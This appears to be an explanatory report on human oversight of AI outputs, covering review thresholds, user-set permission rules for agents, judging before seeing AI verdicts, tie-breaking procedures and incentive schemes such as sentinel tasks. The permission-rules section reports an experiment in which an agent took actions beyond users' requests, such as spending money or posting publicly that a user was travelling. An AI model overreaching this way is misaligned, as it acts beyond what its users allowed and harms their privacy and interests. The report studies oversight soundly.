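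The idea also applies within a long document. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divided the assessment of scientific papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. A language model rated every aspect, and a rule chose which ones to send to a person, favouring those that mattered most to the final score and remained most uncertain after the model's rating. On about 3,400 conference papers, this method predicted the final review scores about as well as full human review did, using only 20% to 30% of the human assessments. But predicting a score is easier than finding a flaw. If the rule doesn't send an aspect to a person, a fatal error in it stays hidden, even if the predicted score is usually close.

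### When the AI is confidently wrong

Even a calibrated AI is sometimes wrong when it is confident. If it is 95% sure of each of 100 answers, about five are wrong, and under this policy nobody sees them. The accuracy figures above already include such errors, and the policy was still more accurate because people reviewing these cases would have introduced more errors than they corrected.

That result depends on treating all mistakes as equally bad. Agarwal and colleagues automated cases with up to a 33% chance of error, which makes sense when overruling a correct answer is as harmful as accepting a wrong one. In the financial briefs, missing a flaw does far more harm than an unnecessary review, so the right threshold is the break-even error rate of 0.85%. A brief should skip review only if the AI's confidence in it is at least 99.15%.

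The more serious danger is that the estimates stop being accurate. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 briefs, 100 of them flawed, and marks 800 as safe. In testing, 0.5% of the briefs it marked safe were flawed. If that rate holds, the other 200 contain 96 of the flawed briefs. Reviewers skip the 800 and spend 20.2 minutes on each of the 200. About six flawed briefs get through review, compared with 8.5 if reviewers checked all 1,000 for 12.3 minutes each, and the team saves 8,300 minutes.

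Now suppose the company changes its document format, and 3% of the briefs marked safe are flawed. About 25 flawed briefs get through. Compared with checking everything, the extra flawed briefs that get through waste about 10,000 minutes, more than the policy saves. Reviewers see only that they are finding 75 flaws instead of 94, which looks like an improvement. Thorough checks of a random 100 of the briefs marked safe would find three flawed ones on average, instead of the expected 0.5. Those checks take about 2,000 minutes, so the policy keeps most of its saving.

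An AI with predictable weaknesses is therefore more useful to a reviewer than you would expect from its average error rate. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Cachon and Hamsa Bastani, recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In the first version of the example, the overall error rate is still 10%, but reviewers can skip two-thirds of the checking because nearly all the flaws are in one pile.

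### Rules that users set in advance

Users can sort approval requests themselves by writing rules before the agent starts. In Yan's experiment with 113 people, one group of 35 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. The rules were meant to help people think more clearly about their limits than they would in the middle of a task, and to leave them fewer requests to answer.

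People who set rules for the agent in advance blocked 20 percentage points less of its overreach than people who approved every action separately. Most had decided little in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the user's request and still took place, users had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

People with rules also approved more of the overreaching actions they were asked about, 67% compared with 40% in the group without rules. Nearly half of those asked let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, compared with a fifth of the group without rules. Selection explains some of this difference, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received no requests. But it can't explain why more of the overreach took place overall in the group with rules. People may have felt that their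 rules had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this.

The comparison is weaker than a fully randomised one because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone. The rules also did not clearly save time. People with rules spent 129 seconds on permissions, including the time to set the rules, compared with 142 seconds for people without them. This difference could be due to chance.

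The 16 firm "never" rules worked as users intended, blocking 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to pay attention. A designer could make firm rules easier to choose by attaching a limit, such as "never spend more than $10 without asking", but this kind of rule still depends on someone reviewing the requests above the limit, which firm rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

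Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may be inclined to approve it before they have checked it. Asking them to give their own answer first should prevent this, and an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues with fictional alien patients offered some support. Under time pressure, people who answered first followed fewer poor recommendations, but they took longer.

A more recent trial found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before listening. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the verdict and could change their answer. All of them had read that the AI was 96% accurate in testing, but it was right in 90% of the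 first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heart sound also came from a different recording than the audio, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, physicians who judged before seeing the AI's verdict were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the verdict first were right 65%. The scores varied so much that chance could explain this gap, but nothing in the results suggests that judging first helped.

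The physicians' first answers, given before they saw the AI's verdict, were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so they could still hear what they had heard before. Accuracy fell because they gave up more correct answers than wrong ones after seeing the verdict. Their confidence in their own judgement had also fallen faster than their trust in the AI.

This was reasonable, given what the physicians had been told. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, then when they disagree, the AI is six times as likely to be right as the physician. That gives the AI about an 86% chance of being right, so the physician should switch. Judging first keeps the AI from influencing someone's first answer, but it doesn't help when they then have good reason to abandon that answer. That may be why it worked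 better with the alien patients, where the AI was much less reliable and people had all the relevant information on the screen.

The physicians needed a better estimate of the AI's current error rate, and they had the evidence for one but didn't use it. The same hypothetical physician would disagree with the AI in about 26% of cases in the first block and 80% in the last. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked whether it had changed. A hospital that recorded physicians' answers before they saw the AI's could count the disagreements automatically and raise an alarm within a dozen or so cases, even if judging first did nothing for the individual decision.

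The method takes far more time when outputs are long. Writing a financial brief from scratch takes 90 minutes, so nobody would do it just to review one. Before opening the draft, a reviewer could instead look up three important figures or list the events the brief should mention.

### Combining independent judgements

If people handle disagreement with an AI badly, someone else could settle it. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie. The study simulated this by pairing up people's answers from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The procedure was right 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice directly, and did at least slightly better in every dataset.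 It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The gain comes from accepting correct advice more often. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people advised directly by the AI gave up their own wrong answer 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, while people advised directly kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

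The procedure is more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Its accuracy rose 10.4 points on cases the AI got right and fell 11.9 points on cases the AI got wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the procedure's advantage disappears if accepting a wrong AI answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This tradeoff may be acceptable for sorting book reviews into positive and negative, but in the example of the brief, a missed flaw does far more harm than a false alarm. If either person objects to something in the brief, someone should open the source, whatever the vote.

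The 47% also shows that the judgements were less independent than the procedure suggests. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the second person would have been equally accurate whether the AI or the first person was wrong. They were less accurate when the AI was wrong because cases that mislead an AI tend to be hard for people too. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, giving the least accurate people a highly accurate second person as a tie-breaker, instead of AI advice, raised accuracy by 17 points.

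### Paying people to stay vigilant

A reviewer who bears little of the harm from a missed flaw has little reason to look for it. A bonus for good work could provide one, but Bastani and Cachon found that such a bonus gets more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When an output is almost certainly right, checking it barely changes the chance that the finished work is right, so a reward for correct work gives the reviewer little reason to check.

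The search model shows how fast the cost rises. Suppose an employer pays a bonus *B* for every brief that goes out correct, measured in minutes of the reviewer's pay. After *V* minutes of checking, another minute raises the chance of a correct brief by (q/κ)·exp(−V/κ). A reviewer who cares only about money continues as long as that increase, multiplied by *B*, is worth more than the minute. To get them to check for *V* minutes, the bonus must therefore be

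B = κ·exp(V/κ) / q

If finding an error takes five minutes on average, getting a reviewer to check for five minutes requires a bonus per correct brief of 136 minutes' pay when the error rate is 10%, and 1,359 minutes' pay when it is 1%. No firm would pay bonuses this large. According to Wharton, firms in this position may delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

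*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that more elaborate bonuses don't solve the problem. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/q. Under any other scheme based on the accuracy of finished work, including random spot checks and bonuses for reaching a target, the payment's value to the reviewer must grow at least in proportion to ln(1/q), which is much slower but still has no upper limit. The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out large fines for missed flaws.

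The paper proposes planting known errors in a small share of outputs, which it calls sentinel tasks, and paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however rare the AI's own errors become. If *ρ* is the share of outputs with a planted error, the bonus per catch must be κ·exp(V/κ)/ρ. With errors planted in 5% of briefs, getting reviewers to check each brief for five minutes requires a bonus of 272 minutes' pay per catch. Reviewers catch 63% of the planted errors, so the bonuses average 8.6 minutes' pay per brief, whether the AI gets 10% of briefs wrong or 0.1%.

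Longer checks are much more expensive because reviewers find few flaws in the later minutes of a search, and the bonus has to be large enough to make even those minutes worthwhile. Getting a purely self-interested reviewer to check for 12.3 minutes would cost 54 minutes' pay per brief, although the employer could recover some of that by lowering basic pay. Most reviewers also care about doing the job properly, so these figures are an upper estimate of what an employer would need to pay.

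Sentinel tasks fail if reviewers can recognise them, because reviewers can then collect the bonus and skip everything else. The paper suggests altering real AI outputs or reusing old AI mistakes that people have corrected. Old mistakes look natural, but paying reviewers to find them mostly rewards looking for easy flaws. The paper reports that the scheme cut the cost of labelling data by about 70% to 80% in two tests, but the tests used simulated reviewers and assumed they would respond to the bonus as the theory predicts.

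An employer could also pay reviewers a bounty for correcting the AI's natural errors. The proofs don't rule this out, because they cover only pay that depends on whether the finished work is right, and a bounty depends on who corrected it. In the search model, the bounty's expected cost is the same 8.6 minutes' pay per brief. But at a 0.1% error rate, a reviewer would earn it only about once in 1,600 briefs, so income from it would depend heavily on luck. Someone would also have to confirm that each correction was needed.

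Employers can reward reviewers for checking without waiting for errors to turn up. When Huang and colleagues added a reward for verification effort to their model of delegation, workers across a wider range of skill levels chose to check the AI's work, and fewer produced worse work than they would have by hand. The benefit varied with skill. In practice, an employer can't see effort and would have to reward something visible, such as opening the source, which a reviewer can do without reading it.

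Money doesn't give supervisors more time either. Naito points out that even motivated supervisors can review only so much, and that more approvals mean more follow-up work, such as answering applicants or handling complaints, however accurate the AI is.

### A worked choice for one team

In this example, a team reviews 600 financial briefs a month and spends five minutes on each. The AI gets 10% of the briefs wrong, and a flaw takes five minutes to find on average. The manager can pay for one change: links that halve the search time, twice as much time per brief, or a second reviewer who also spends five minutes. The last column of the table replaces the single search time with the earlier mixture, in which half the flaws take two minutes to find and half take 20.

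| Change | Reviewers' time per brief | Escape rate, all flaws alike | Escape rate, easy and hard flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 min | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Halve every search time | 5 min | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Double the time | 10 min | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Second reviewer, same method | 10 min | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Second reviewer, different method | 10 min | 1.4% | 0.6% |

Reviewers catch the same number of flaws with any of the first three changes, because only total search time divided by κ matters in the search model, and each change doubles it. Counting checking, repairs and later damage, a brief takes 27.7 minutes now, 19.0 with double the search time or a second reviewer, and 14.0 with links. Links therefore save another five minutes per brief, or 50 hours a month, before counting the time needed to make them. They are the best choice if software adds them automatically. If someone needs more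 than five minutes per brief to add them by hand, doubling the search time takes less time overall.

Doubling the review time is the simplest change to require and the easiest to evade. Adding a second reviewer takes as much extra reviewer time but also brings a fresh look at the output, which the model doesn't account for. That helps if the first reviewer's attention had wandered, but not if both reviewers find the flaw hard to spot.

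Two reviewers are independent if the second is equally likely to catch a flaw whether or not the first caught it. If each misses a share *m* of the flaws and their misses have a correlation of *r*, both miss

m² + r·m(1 − m)

In the mixture, each reviewer misses 43% of the flaws, and both miss the same 31%, compared with the 19% expected if they were independent. Their misses have a correlation of about 0.5, even though the reviewers never speak to each other.

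Reviewers can miss more flaws when they talk to each other or see each other's decisions. If all flaws are alike but the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and only skims the brief for a minute, 3.0% of briefs go out flawed instead of 1.4%. Two reviewers who both read the same AI summary first are also both likely to miss whatever it left out.

The last row of the table shows what a second reviewer can add by working differently. Suppose the first reviewer compares the figures in the draft with the filings, while the second reads the filings first and lists what the brief should mention. If flaws that take one reviewer 20 minutes to find take the other only two minutes, only 0.6% of briefs go out flawed. Each brief then takes up 14.8 minutes in all, compared with 24.1 for links that halve every search time and 29.1 for a second reviewer who repeats the first one's method.

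The manager can find out which column applies before spending the money by having two reviewers independently check the same briefs with seeded flaws. If the second reviewer catches about 63% of the flaws the first caught and about 63% of those the first missed, the flaws are alike and the team should buy the links. If the rates are nearer 78% and 29%, the flaws are a mixture and the team should hire someone to start from the filings. Forty seeded flaws are usually enough to distinguish the two patterns, provided they include some that earlier reviewers missed.
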